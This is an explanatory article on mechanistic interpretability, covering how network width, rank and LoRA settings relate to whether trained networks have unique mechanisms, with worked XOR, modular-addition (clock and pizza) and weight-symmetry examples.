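# Network capacity and the non-uniqueness of learned mechanisms

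## What capacity, rank and mechanism mean in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose its general layout, supply examples, and let an optimisation routine adjust the numbers until the outputs are right. They do not write the procedure that turns an input into an output, and quite different procedures can produce the same outputs. An explanation of how a trained network works may therefore not be the only one that fits, and a second network trained on the same examples may need a different explanation altogether.

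Both uncertainties may grow with size, since a large network has room for more procedures than a small one. Testing this requires defining more precisely what "size" means and what counts as a procedure.

### Units, weights and circuits

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, and the output layer holds the answer. The layers between them are called hidden because the training examples specify only the inputs and the desired outputs. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the error on the examples.

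Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover a human-readable procedure from a network's trained weights. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) divide a complete explanation into an algorithm (the "what") and a map from the algorithm's variables to particular parts of the network (the "where"). Mechanism here means that pair. A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections, with at least one path from input to output, to which researchers attribute a behaviour. The simplest test of a circuit is to delete everything else and check whether the outputs stay the same. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different output from the full network, and a circuit that reproduces the full network's behaviour is faithful.

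An intervention is a change that an experimenter forces on the network while it runs. Deleting parts is one kind, and the interchange intervention is a more delicate kind. The experimenter runs the network on one input (the source), records the activation of some unit, then runs the network on another input (the base) and overwrites that unit with the recorded value. If the unit holds a variable of the proposed algorithm, making the same swap in the algorithm should predict the network's new output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of base and source pairs for which this prediction is correct.

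Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret its parts, while others write down a candidate algorithm and then search the activations for where the network might implement it.

### One function, two algorithms

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each true (1) or false (0), and returns true when exactly one of them is true. One algorithm for computing it, here called the not-both algorithm, checks that at least one input is true but not both: (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). Another, here called the two-case algorithm, checks for A without B or B without A: (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). The table gives every intermediate value.

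| A | B | A OR B | A AND B | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | Output of either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms give the same output for all four possible inputs, so input-output testing cannot tell them apart. Their intermediate values differ, however. When both inputs are true, the not-both algorithm has two true intermediate values and the two-case algorithm has none.

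A network whose units output 1 if their weighted sum plus bias is positive, and 0 otherwise, can implement either algorithm with two hidden units. For the not-both algorithm, one hidden unit computes OR by testing whether A + B exceeds 0.5, and the other computes AND by testing whether A + B exceeds 1.5. The output unit subtracts the AND activation from the OR activation and returns 1 if the result exceeds 0.5. For the two-case algorithm, the hidden units test whether A − B exceeds 0.5 and whether B − A exceeds 0.5, and the output unit returns 1 if their sum exceeds 0.5.

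An interchange intervention distinguishes these two hand-built networks. Suppose someone proposes that the two-case network runs the not-both algorithm, and that one of its hidden units holds the value of A OR B. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, carrying over the source's value of A OR B in the not-both algorithm changes the output from 0 to 1, because A AND B is still 0. In the two-case network, both hidden units are 0 on both inputs, so swapping either one changes nothing. Whichever hidden unit is swapped, the network's output matches the proposal's prediction on only ten of the sixteen pairs of base and source, while a correct proposal would match on all sixteen.

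Hand-built networks are an easy case because they contain only what their designer put there. Trained networks are messier. In one with two hidden layers of three units, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR without error. They also listed 56 distinct formulas for XOR using only AND, OR and negation, nested at most three deep, so there are more candidate algorithms than the two above.

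The two hand-built networks are functionally equivalent on the four inputs in the table, meaning that they give the same outputs for those inputs. They give different outputs when A = 0.3 and B = 0.3. A + B is then 0.6, so the not-both network returns 1, while A − B is 0, so the two-case network returns 0. Equivalence on a stated set of inputs is a weaker claim than equivalence on all inputs, and for large models the stated set is usually a small sample of the possible inputs.

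### Measuring capacity

Capacity is how much a network with a given layout could represent. Three measures of it are width, the number of units in a layer; depth, the number of layers; and parameter count, the total number of weights and biases. Each of the hand-built XOR networks has one hidden layer of width two and nine parameters (six weights and three biases). Doubling the depth of a deep network roughly doubles its parameter count, but doubling the width roughly quadruples the count, because two neighbouring hidden layers with k units each have k² weights between them.

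The rank of the weight matrix between two layers is the number of linearly independent rows it has. In the not-both network, the two hidden units have weights (1, 1) and (1, 1), so both depend only on the sum A + B and differ only in their thresholds. In the two-case network, the weights are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so both units depend only on the difference A − B. Both matrices have rank 1, although a 2×2 matrix can have rank 2. The two networks therefore have the same width, depth, parameter count and rank, but run different algorithms. Capacity limits which mechanisms a network could contain, but does not determine which one it does contain.

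The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. The stretch factors are the singular values, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. After training, singular values are rarely exactly zero but many may be tiny, so the strict rank is a poor description of what a matrix does. Researchers instead estimate an effective rank, the number of directions with appreciable singular values. They estimate it in different ways, and the choice matters. The table applies three common measures to a matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1.

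| Measure | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rank | Count the singular values that are not zero | 4 |
| Stable rank | Sum of squared singular values, divided by the largest squared singular value | 1.03 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | Turn the squared singular values into shares that add up to 1; take the exponential of their Shannon entropy | 1.18 |
| 99% energy rank | Fewest singular values whose squares make up 99% of the sum of squares | 3 |

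The same matrix can have an effective rank of about 1 or of 3, depending on how effective rank is measured. Trends within a single paper are safe to follow, but figures from different papers are often not comparable.

Whether any of these numbers is large or small depends on the task. A network needs at least two hidden units of the kind above to compute XOR. With only one, it could divide the inputs only by a single straight line, and no straight line separates the inputs for which XOR is true from those for which it is false. Any capacity beyond the minimum for a task is spare. A network with two hidden layers of three units each has plenty of spare capacity if it only has to compute XOR, and less if it has to compute more. Méloux and colleagues tested this by training networks of that size to compute between one and six logic gates at once from the same two inputs. The number of valid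 explanations per gate fell as they added gates, up to four, after which the change was no longer statistically significant. The hidden layers stayed the same size throughout, so raw size cannot explain the fall.

Méloux and colleagues note that making a network larger could either raise or lower the number of valid explanations. A larger network has more places where an algorithm might sit, which should raise the number. But it might also use only a small fraction of its units and leave the rest inactive, which could lower the number. The net effect depends on how much of the network is used after training.

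### Capacity that training leaves unused

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a useful example because the experimenter sets the available rank directly. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning, which means training an already capable model further on a new task. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method keeps the original weight matrix W frozen and learns only an update ΔW = (α/r)BA. If W is m × n, then B is m × r, A is r × n, and α is a scaling constant. The rank of BA cannot exceed r, which is called the nominal rank. LoRA trains r(m + n) numbers per matrix, while full fine-tuning trains mn. For a 768 × 768 matrix, LoRA at r = 8 trains 12,288 numbers, compared with 589,824 for full fine-tuning. At r = 768, BA could in principle equal any update to that matrix.

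In practice, LoRA updates leave most of the extra rank unused. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping fine-tuned two sizes of the language model RoBERTa on three language-understanding tasks, with nominal ranks from 1 up to the full dimension of the layer. The stable rank of the update grew much more slowly than the nominal rank and stayed within a narrow range. They chose the best learning rate separately for each configuration, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to fully explain the result. They interpret it as a failure of optimisation, in which high-rank LoRA can represent the update that full fine-tuning would find, but training does not reach it.

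In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen 3 8B, by reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. They report the entropy-based measure, averaged over the model's adapted layers.

| Nominal rank | Trainable parameters | Mean effective rank of the update | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22 million | 4.7 | 78.1% |
| 64 | 174 million | 13.8 | 73.1% |
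| 256 | 696 million | 18.0 | 2.3% |

The last row comes from a run that had failed, so it is weak evidence about how a working model uses its rank. The rows for 8 and 64 are the ones to rely on: nominal rank rose eightfold and effective rank a little less than threefold. The same experiments also give a rough idea of how little the task required. An update of nominal rank 1, with 2.7 million trainable parameters, reached 79.3%, as good as any LoRA run in the sweep. Measured against that, nearly all of the rank in the 64 run was spare. (These are mostly single runs, and results for other methods in the same study varied by several percentage points from seed to seed, so the small differences among the working runs should not carry much weight.)

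At least some of this comes from the training recipe rather than the tasks. The usual scaling multiplies the update by α/r, so with a fixed α a high-rank update gets a much smaller multiplier. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) reports that, under this scaling, the gradients used to adjust the weights collapse as the rank rises, and large ranks end up performing no differently from very small ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured the effect of changing the scaling by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With α fixed at 8, updates of nominal rank 768 stayed below an effective rank of 50. With α set to twice the rank, they exceeded 100. Full fine-tuning exceeded 400. Kazakov and Javat kept α at 32 throughout, so their rank-256 run had a multiplier 32 times smaller than their rank-8 run, and a different scaling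 might well have given a steeper rise.

Still, the scaling does not account for everything, because even with the better setting, an effective rank somewhat above 100 is far short of 768. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect a shortfall. Its main theorem shows that, under gradient descent and some conditions on the starting point, the stable rank of a LoRA update is at most a constant multiple of the stable rank of the full gradient. Because B starts at zero and grows slowly, one part of the update dominates, and that part takes its directions from the gradient. So if the examples push the weights in only a few directions, the update will have few effective directions too, and a larger r does not add any. The constant is too large for the theorem to predict an actual value, but the theorem does establish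 that the limit on the update does not rise with r as long as the gradient's stable rank stays bounded.

Recurrent networks show the same pattern more starkly. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at every time step, which lets it hold information in memory. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which a second group of units divides the activity of the main group, as some brain circuits appear to do. They used two tasks. In the integration task, the network had to track an angle, given its starting value and a stream of velocities. In the "saccade" task, named after the eye movement it imitates, the network had to remember an angle through a delay with no input and then report it. The networks had 128 units, and each recurrent weight matrix was the product of two thinner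 matrices, with a nominal rank of 8, 16, 24 or 32. After training, the 99% energy rank was about 3.5 to 4 on the integration task and about 2 on the saccade task, regardless of the nominal rank.

The effective ranks of 4 and 2 depend strongly on the architecture and on how the weights are written, so they may not be the true sizes of the two tasks. The same design without a bottleneck settled at about 23 to 27 on the same tasks, and two standard recurrent designs, the GRU and the LSTM, reached about 121 out of 128 on the integration task (neither learned the saccade task). Gu and colleagues take their result to show that the tasks are low-dimensional, and a small number is plausible because an angle is a single quantity that moves around a circle. They attribute the extra compression to the product form, in which strong directions reinforce each other during training. Some of the compression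 may also come from the weights in their design all being positive, since a matrix of positive numbers tends to have one dominant singular value whatever the network has learned, and this alone would lower a measure based on 99% of the energy.

These results mean that nominal rank is only an upper limit, so a study of multiple mechanisms that varies nominal rank alone may hardly change the rank the network uses. However, the GRU and LSTM figures are a reason not to assume that networks always leave spare capacity unused. A low effective rank also doesn't imply a single mechanism, since the two hand-built XOR networks use different mechanisms and both have rank 1.

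### One network, or many

The phrase "more than one mechanism" can mean two things. Multiplicity within a network is the number of distinct explanations of one trained network, with its weights fixed, that pass the same tests. Variation across networks, which some papers call solution degeneracy, is how much separately trained networks differ internally while performing equally well.

Neither answer follows from the other. If a hundred training runs on XOR all ended in the same weights, there would be no variation across networks, but those weights might still contain dozens of circuits that each qualify as the explanation. If half the runs instead ended in the hand-built not-both network and half in the two-case network, variation across networks would be large, but an interchange test on any one of them could still rule out the wrong algorithm.

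Capacity could affect non-uniqueness within a network differently from non-uniqueness across networks. Within a network, spare units create more subsets that might qualify as circuits. Across networks, spare width might let training reach more distinct solutions, or it might make separate runs more alike by averaging out differences in their random starting weights. Networks of different widths are also hard to compare because width can alter feature learning, the extent to which training changes the internal features from their random starting point.

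A mechanism is identifiable if the evidence and the stated criteria leave exactly one candidate, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore, such as the order of the hidden units. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, does not change the network's function. A change to the weights that preserves the function is called a symmetry. Méloux and colleagues took the term "identifiable" from statistics, and they point out that interpretability researchers rarely state identifiability as an assumption but often write as though it held, with phrases such as "discover the circuit". The word "the" can imply two separate claims: that this network contains only one circuit for the behaviour, or that any network with the same training would contain it. An experiment on a single network can support the first claim, but testing the second requires experiments on other networks.

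## When two mechanisms count as different

Counting every reordering of the hidden units as a new mechanism is far too fine, while a description as loose as "it sorts the list" makes all networks that sort correctly count as the same. Useful counts fall between these extremes, and each depends on which differences the person counting chooses to ignore.

### Five levels of sameness

Weights are the finest level of comparison. The OR unit in the hand-built not-both network tests whether A + B exceeds 0.5. Suppose a second network replaces it with a unit that tests whether 2A + 2B exceeds 1. That unit's weights and bias are twice as large, but every activation is the same on every input. Researchers almost always treat this kind of symmetry as trivial.

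Two networks can also produce the same outputs through different hidden activations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, displayed together, formed a picture of two elephants. The altered network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before.

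Two circuits can sit in different places, or have different numbers of components, and still carry out the same algorithm. In one common test, a language model completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The right completion is "Mary". Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite earlier work that found the same interpretation of this behaviour in small and large models from the Pythia family, although the larger models' circuits had more components.

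The two XOR solutions differ at the level of the algorithm, because relabelling units cannot turn "at least one" and "both" into "A without B" and "B without A".

Finally, solutions that agree throughout training may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. A transformer processes sequences, and its attention layers let each position draw on information from other positions, in proportions that depend on the input. One attention layer is enough for sorting, but these networks had two. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second, some networks still sorted perfectly and the others failed almost completely. With both layers in place, all the networks sorted lists of 16 correctly, but only those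 that needed the second layer kept working on longer lists.

The networks that relied on one layer could not sort a shuffled run of consecutive numbers, even a short one. Random lists of 16 rarely contain many numbers that are close in value, so ordinary tests at that length did not reveal the weakness. Longer lists from the same range contain more of them, which made the weakness obvious. So the two kinds of network were functionally equivalent on nearly all the lists of 16 that anyone was likely to sample, but not on every possible list of 16.

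Width affected which kind appeared. With numbers from 1 to 256, every training run produced a network that relied on both layers when the internal vector for each number had 32 entries, and no run did when it had 80. Separately trained networks therefore agreed at both ends of this range, and the variation across networks lay in the middle. (Even "two kinds" is a coarse count. Among the networks that relied on both layers, some could handle close neighbours with the first attention layer alone and a minority could not.)

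### What a fixed function leaves open

In linear networks, we can calculate exactly how much the weights can vary once the outputs are fixed. These networks apply no nonlinear function, so one with a single hidden layer computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, and its hidden activations are W₁x. Braun and colleagues derived all pairs of weight matrices that minimize training error, for any training data, provided that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output.

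The smallest network Braun and colleagues use as an illustration has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output. With input weights u₁ and u₂ and output weight v, its output is v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂). If the only training example has inputs (1, 0) and target 1, the error is zero whenever v × u₁ = 1, and u₂ can be any number because its input is zero. The hidden activation is u₁, which can be any number except zero. Braun and colleagues then add further requirements, which give four classes of solution.

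| Class of solution | Added demand | Solutions in the three-weight network |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | None | v × u₁ = 1, any u₂ |
| Least-squares | Smallest overall map from input to output | v × u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0 |
| Minimum representation norm | Smallest hidden activations and output weights | u₁ = v = 1 or u₁ = v = −1, any u₂ |
| Minimum weight norm | Smallest weights | u₁ = v = 1 or u₁ = v = −1, u₂ = 0 |

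Noise on the inputs favours the second row of the table. If random noise with variance σ² disturbs both inputs, the expected squared error is σ²(1 + v²u₂²), which is smallest when u₂ = 0, whether the hidden activation is 1 or 100. Noise on the weights instead produces an expected squared error of σ²(u₁² + v²) + σ⁴. When the noise is slight, this error is about 5,000 times as large for a network with u₁ = 100 and v = 0.01 as for one with both weights equal to 1. Robustness to noisy weights therefore fixes the size of the hidden activation.

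The same holds in larger linear networks, where it is natural to compare solutions by their representational similarity matrices. Such a matrix lists the dot product of the hidden activation vectors for every pair of inputs. General and least-squares solutions allow almost any such matrix. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this on a task in which the network had to place items in a tree-shaped hierarchy. They found a zero-error solution whose hidden activations traced the outline of an elephant and bore no relation to the tree. In each of the two minimum-norm classes, solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden activations. This leaves the dot products unchanged, so the training data determine the similarity matrix.

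Good performance on new data does not narrow the set in this way. Braun and colleagues proved that a network can have the lowest achievable error on a second dataset and still have almost arbitrary hidden activations. The two minimum-norm requirements each determine a unique similarity structure, but not always the same one. In the hierarchy task, the similarity matrix of the minimum-representation-norm solution followed the tree, while that of the minimum-weight-norm solution mixed the tree with accidental similarities among the input codes. The two structures coincide when the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

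The derivation shows how capacity affects which solutions exist, but not which ones training finds. The general solution contains a matrix of nearly free numbers with one row per hidden unit, so each extra unit adds ways for two networks to differ in their activations. The formulas for the similarity matrices of the minimum-norm solutions do not contain the hidden width, so these solutions all have the same similarity matrices, however wide the network is.

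The three-weight network also shows that the levels cannot be ranked from loosest to strictest, because two settings can produce identical activations on the training data and still behave differently on other inputs. For example, the settings (u₁, u₂, v) = (1, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 1) produce the same hidden activation on the training example, but for the new input (1, 1) the first returns 1 and the second returns 4.

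No comparable derivation exists for nonlinear networks, but Braun and colleagues got similar results by experiment. They trained eight digit-recognition networks, each with 1,024 hidden units, from small initial weights. They then applied changes that preserve the function exactly, such as adding units with no outgoing weights. Test accuracy stayed the same without noise. With noise on the weights, accuracy fell faster in the networks with rescaled or added units than in the originals.

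These results matter in practice because many researchers judge whether two networks work alike by how well a linear formula predicts one network's activations from the other's. In simulations on linear networks, Braun and colleagues found that prediction accuracy depended mainly on each network's class of solution. Accuracy could be high for networks that computed different functions and low for networks that computed the same one.

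### Clock and pizza

The best-studied dispute about whether two algorithms count as different concerns algorithms for modular addition. The task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, called the modulus. Adding hours on a clock is modular addition with p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two algorithms for modular addition in trained networks. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a twelve-hour clock face, each number's angle is 30° times its value, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had described, adds the angles. For 10 + 3, the total is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1.

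The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two positions instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at 15°. The midpoint for 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies on the same line on the other side of the centre. Every pair with this sum has its midpoint on this line, and each other possible answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint falls on.

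Zhong and colleagues express the difference through the score, or logit, that the network gives each candidate answer c. Write w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number that sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The scores for inputs a and b are then:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. For numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, it is zero. The midpoint is then the centre, which lies on every line, so the algorithm cannot find the answer.

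The algorithms also need different operations. Adding angles requires multiplication, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Attention can multiply in this way because it multiplies activations by weights that depend on the input. The pizza algorithm has to double the angle of a line, which it can do with absolute values because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLU units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise.

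Zhong and colleagues trained networks with p = 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with a version whose attention weights were constant. In the constant-attention network, they isolated one circle at a time and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, against about 75% for the clock formula. Both networks used several circles with different spacings. The constant-attention network answered 32.8% of the inputs correctly with only one circle kept and 91.4% with three. Numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another, so the other circles can compensate where one fails. The standard transformer reached 100% with three circles.

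To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of constant and learned attention in one-layer networks, along with the networks' width, from 32 to 512. Networks with more learned attention tended to learn the clock rather than the pizza. In wider networks, it took a larger share of learned attention to make the clock the more likely result. They attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more capable but helping attention less, because each attention weight remains a single number. Capacity therefore affects *which* algorithm appears, but this result does not show that more algorithms are available to wider networks.

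The experiment also leaves out most of the networks, because it compares only those that arranged the numbers in circles. These made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for future work.

A single network may use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others. A complete explanation of such a network would have to include both algorithms, so the mix does not count as multiplicity within a network.

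### One algorithm or two

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza networks actually carry out the same algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem is a result in number theory about identifying a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both. Each of these sets of numbers sharing a remainder is called a coset, and the answer is the number where the two cosets overlap.

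A unit whose activation rises and falls as a wave can supply such a clue. In addition modulo 66, a wave with 11 cycles repeats every 6 numbers, so the unit responds equally to all numbers that share a remainder after division by 6. In addition modulo 67, which is prime, the same wave never repeats exactly, so the unit responds strongly to some numbers and slightly less to others a step or two away in the cycle. McCracken and colleagues call this set of numbers an approximate coset. One wave leaves many candidate answers, but several waves with different frequencies all peak together only at the correct one.

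The number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin provably grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For p = 59, the bound implies that five randomly chosen frequencies are enough, with 90% probability, for the correct answer's score to exceed every other by at least a tenth of the top score. In trained clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus.

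They also fitted simple waves to the units of networks with one to four layers, under many training settings, and replaced the units with the fitted versions, which usually preserved accuracy. The fits were better in wider networks, where fewer units contained a second frequency. Extra width therefore made the networks look more alike at the level of single units.

Some of the evidence fits less well. In the later layers of deep transformers, simple waves in a and b were not enough, so McCracken and colleagues had to add terms that depend directly on a + b. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the input numbers used every available frequency, about p/2 of them, although a few would have been enough. Adding a layer or a learned representation sharply reduced this number, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

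They argue that the clock and pizza circuits, though different in detail, are two implementations of one algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connected points, which programmers can write with different data structures without changing the algorithm.

This unifying description is specific enough to be false of a network that memorised every sum, and it correctly predicts how many frequencies appear, so it avoids the risk that a vague enough description will unify anything. But it omits information that the finer description contains. If we know that a network runs the pizza algorithm, we can predict that damage to its circles will hurt some values of a − b far more than others, as Zhong and colleagues saw when they isolated single circles. Someone predicting failures after damage should therefore count two algorithms, though one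 is enough for predicting how many frequencies a network will use for a larger modulus.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an interpretation without first writing the interpretation down. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. No one can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so they sample some by altering or removing components outside a network's circuit. The network should still behave the same way, and the altered version counts as another implementation of the same interpretation.

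The test then measures the distance between two networks by how well linear maps convert the hidden activations of each into those of the other. In each round, it checks whether the first network is closer to an altered copy of itself or to the second network, then repeats the check for the second network. The final score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is 0 if both networks are always closer to their own copies. It is 1 if the copies are closer only half the time, in which case the two families can't be distinguished by their activations.

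To calibrate the test with known algorithms, Sun and Toneva hand-built transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list and compared it with the correct sequence, and the other two counted and looked for duplicates. They generated 100 variants of each algorithm. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. One could therefore count six algorithms or two, depending on the congruity threshold.

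Sun and Toneva compared Pythia models with GPT-2, an older family of language models, on the task with John and Mary. The models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why. If the result holds up, a researcher could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to one many times larger.

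The test doesn't require a stated algorithm, but it does require a circuit to determine which components can be safely altered. If several circuits in a network pass the usual checks, the choice among them could change the altered copies and perhaps the score. The test also relies on linear maps, which is another reason for caution given Braun and colleagues' findings, although comparing each network with its own altered copies gives some protection that a single similarity score lacks.

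Sun and Toneva state that equivalence depends on a chosen level of abstraction. If an interpretation specifies every operation in the circuit, it has exactly one implementation, so any difference between two networks makes them distinct. If it consists of a single step that turns the input into the output, every network with the right outputs implements it. They prove, under several assumptions, that a large enough gap between two networks' activations rules out close equivalence. Similar activations give a weaker guarantee that two interpretations are equivalent, because Sun and Toneva's upper bound on the difference between them grows with the variety of implementations each one allows. For very abstract interpretations, similar activations are therefore little evidence of equivalence.

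### Counting the changes that an implementation allows

In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) proposes comparing implementations by how they respond to small changes. For example, one network might store a separate answer for each pair of numbers in modular addition, while another applies a single shared rule. Both can give exactly the same probabilities for every answer. But changing one stored answer leaves the others unchanged, while changing the shared rule affects every pair.

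To turn this into a number, a researcher first specifies which internal quantities may vary and which must stay tied together. Lžičař calls this specification an implementation chart. The next step is to compute how each output score responds to a small change in each quantity, which gives a matrix known as the Jacobian. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which the predictions can change. (This is the rank of a table of responses, not of a weight matrix.)

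Raising all p scores for an input by the same amount does not change the probabilities, so each input has p − 1 meaningful directions of change. The lookup table can change its scores for each of the p² inputs separately, so its rank is p²(p − 1). The shared rule's rank is only p − 1. For p = 5, the ranks are 100 and 4. Unused and duplicated parameters do not affect the rank, so that kind of spare capacity would not inflate either number.

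Lžičař measured these ranks in trained networks and got the predicted values, but the ranks depend heavily on the specification. For p = 5, the same trained network had rank 100 when all its weights could vary and rank 4 when Lžičař allowed only shared changes. Untrained networks with random weights had the same ranks, so the measurement gives no evidence that training produced a shared rule.

A harder test used transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the correct intermediate steps were also known. Lžičař removed a known component and checked which specification could explain the effect on held-out inputs. The correct one left almost no error, while the named alternatives left a relative error of at least 0.67. This success is less impressive because Lžičař used the compiler's own information to choose what to remove. At the final output step, all 500 randomly chosen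 alternatives did as well as the correct specification.

Lžičař presents the method as a way to evaluate a proposed mechanism, not to discover one. The specification has to come from other evidence, such as the architecture or earlier interventions, and several specifications may be reasonable. Two mechanisms of equal rank may still be different, because they may respond differently to larger changes. The comparison also requires identical probabilities, not just identical answers. A clock circle and a pizza circle put the candidate answers in the same order but with different confidence, so the method cannot determine whether they are one mechanism or two.

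## How spare hidden units multiply equivalent weight settings

A network with more hidden units than its function requires can compute that function with infinitely many weight settings. For networks with one hidden layer, researchers can list the weight changes that preserve the function and, under some conditions, prove that the list is complete.

Such a network computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_M σ(w_M·x + b_M)

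where M is the width, σ is the nonlinear function, w and b are a unit's input weights and bias, and a is its output weight. A weight setting is one choice of all these numbers. Two settings are equivalent here if they give the same output for every possible input.

### Changes that preserve the function

The order of the units doesn't change the sum, so M different units can be arranged in M! equivalent ways. Four units have 24 arrangements, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

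ReLU units also have a scaling symmetry. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so multiplying w and b by that number and dividing a by it leaves the network's function unchanged. Tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, lacks this symmetry, but tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of w, b and a together also preserves the function. Reordering, scaling and sign-flipping are all possible without a spare unit.

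A spare hidden unit lets a network split one unit into two without changing the network's output. Two units with the same input weights w and bias b but output weights a′ and a″ together contribute (a′ + a″)σ(w·x + b), the same as a single unit with output weight a′ + a″. A unit with output weight 3 can therefore become two copies with output weights 1 and 2, or 10 and −7.

A spare unit can also have an output weight of zero, in which case it does nothing and its input weights can take any values. Two copies of a unit with output weights 5 and −5 cancel each other out, but deleting only one of them changes the output by up to 5 if the units use tanh. A researcher who deleted units one at a time would conclude that both were important, although deleting both together would leave the output unchanged.

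### Two tanh units in a wider network

The function f(x) = 3 tanh(x) + 2 tanh(2x) needs two tanh units. Unit A has input weight 1 and output weight 3, unit B has input weight 2 and output weight 2, and both have zero bias.

Leaving aside sign flips, idle units and cancelling groups, every unit in a wider network that computes f must be a copy of A or B, and each original must have at least one copy. There are 2^M ways to assign M units to two originals, but two of these use only one original, which leaves 2^M − 2. Within an assignment, the output weights of A's copies must add up to 3 and those of B's copies to 2. These two constraints on the M output weights leave M − 2 free dimensions. At width 3, for example, the input weights could be 1, 1 and 2, and the output weights t, 3 − t and 2, for any value of t.

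| Width | Assignments | Assignments that differ by more than reordering | Free dimensions in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 30 | 4 | 3 |

Most of the growth in the second column comes from reordering the units. If we ignore their order, the number of copies of A fully describes an assignment, so each extra unit adds only one distinct assignment.

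Including idle units gives larger numbers. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, derived a general count for smooth activation functions. They excluded ReLU because of its scaling symmetry, and their count does not include tanh's sign flips. For a function that needs two units, they found 12 families of equivalent settings at width 3: six in which two units copy the same original and six in which one unit is idle. Their formula gives 62 families at width 4. They also proved that no other settings reach zero error, given a technical condition on the activation function and unlimited data covering the whole input space.

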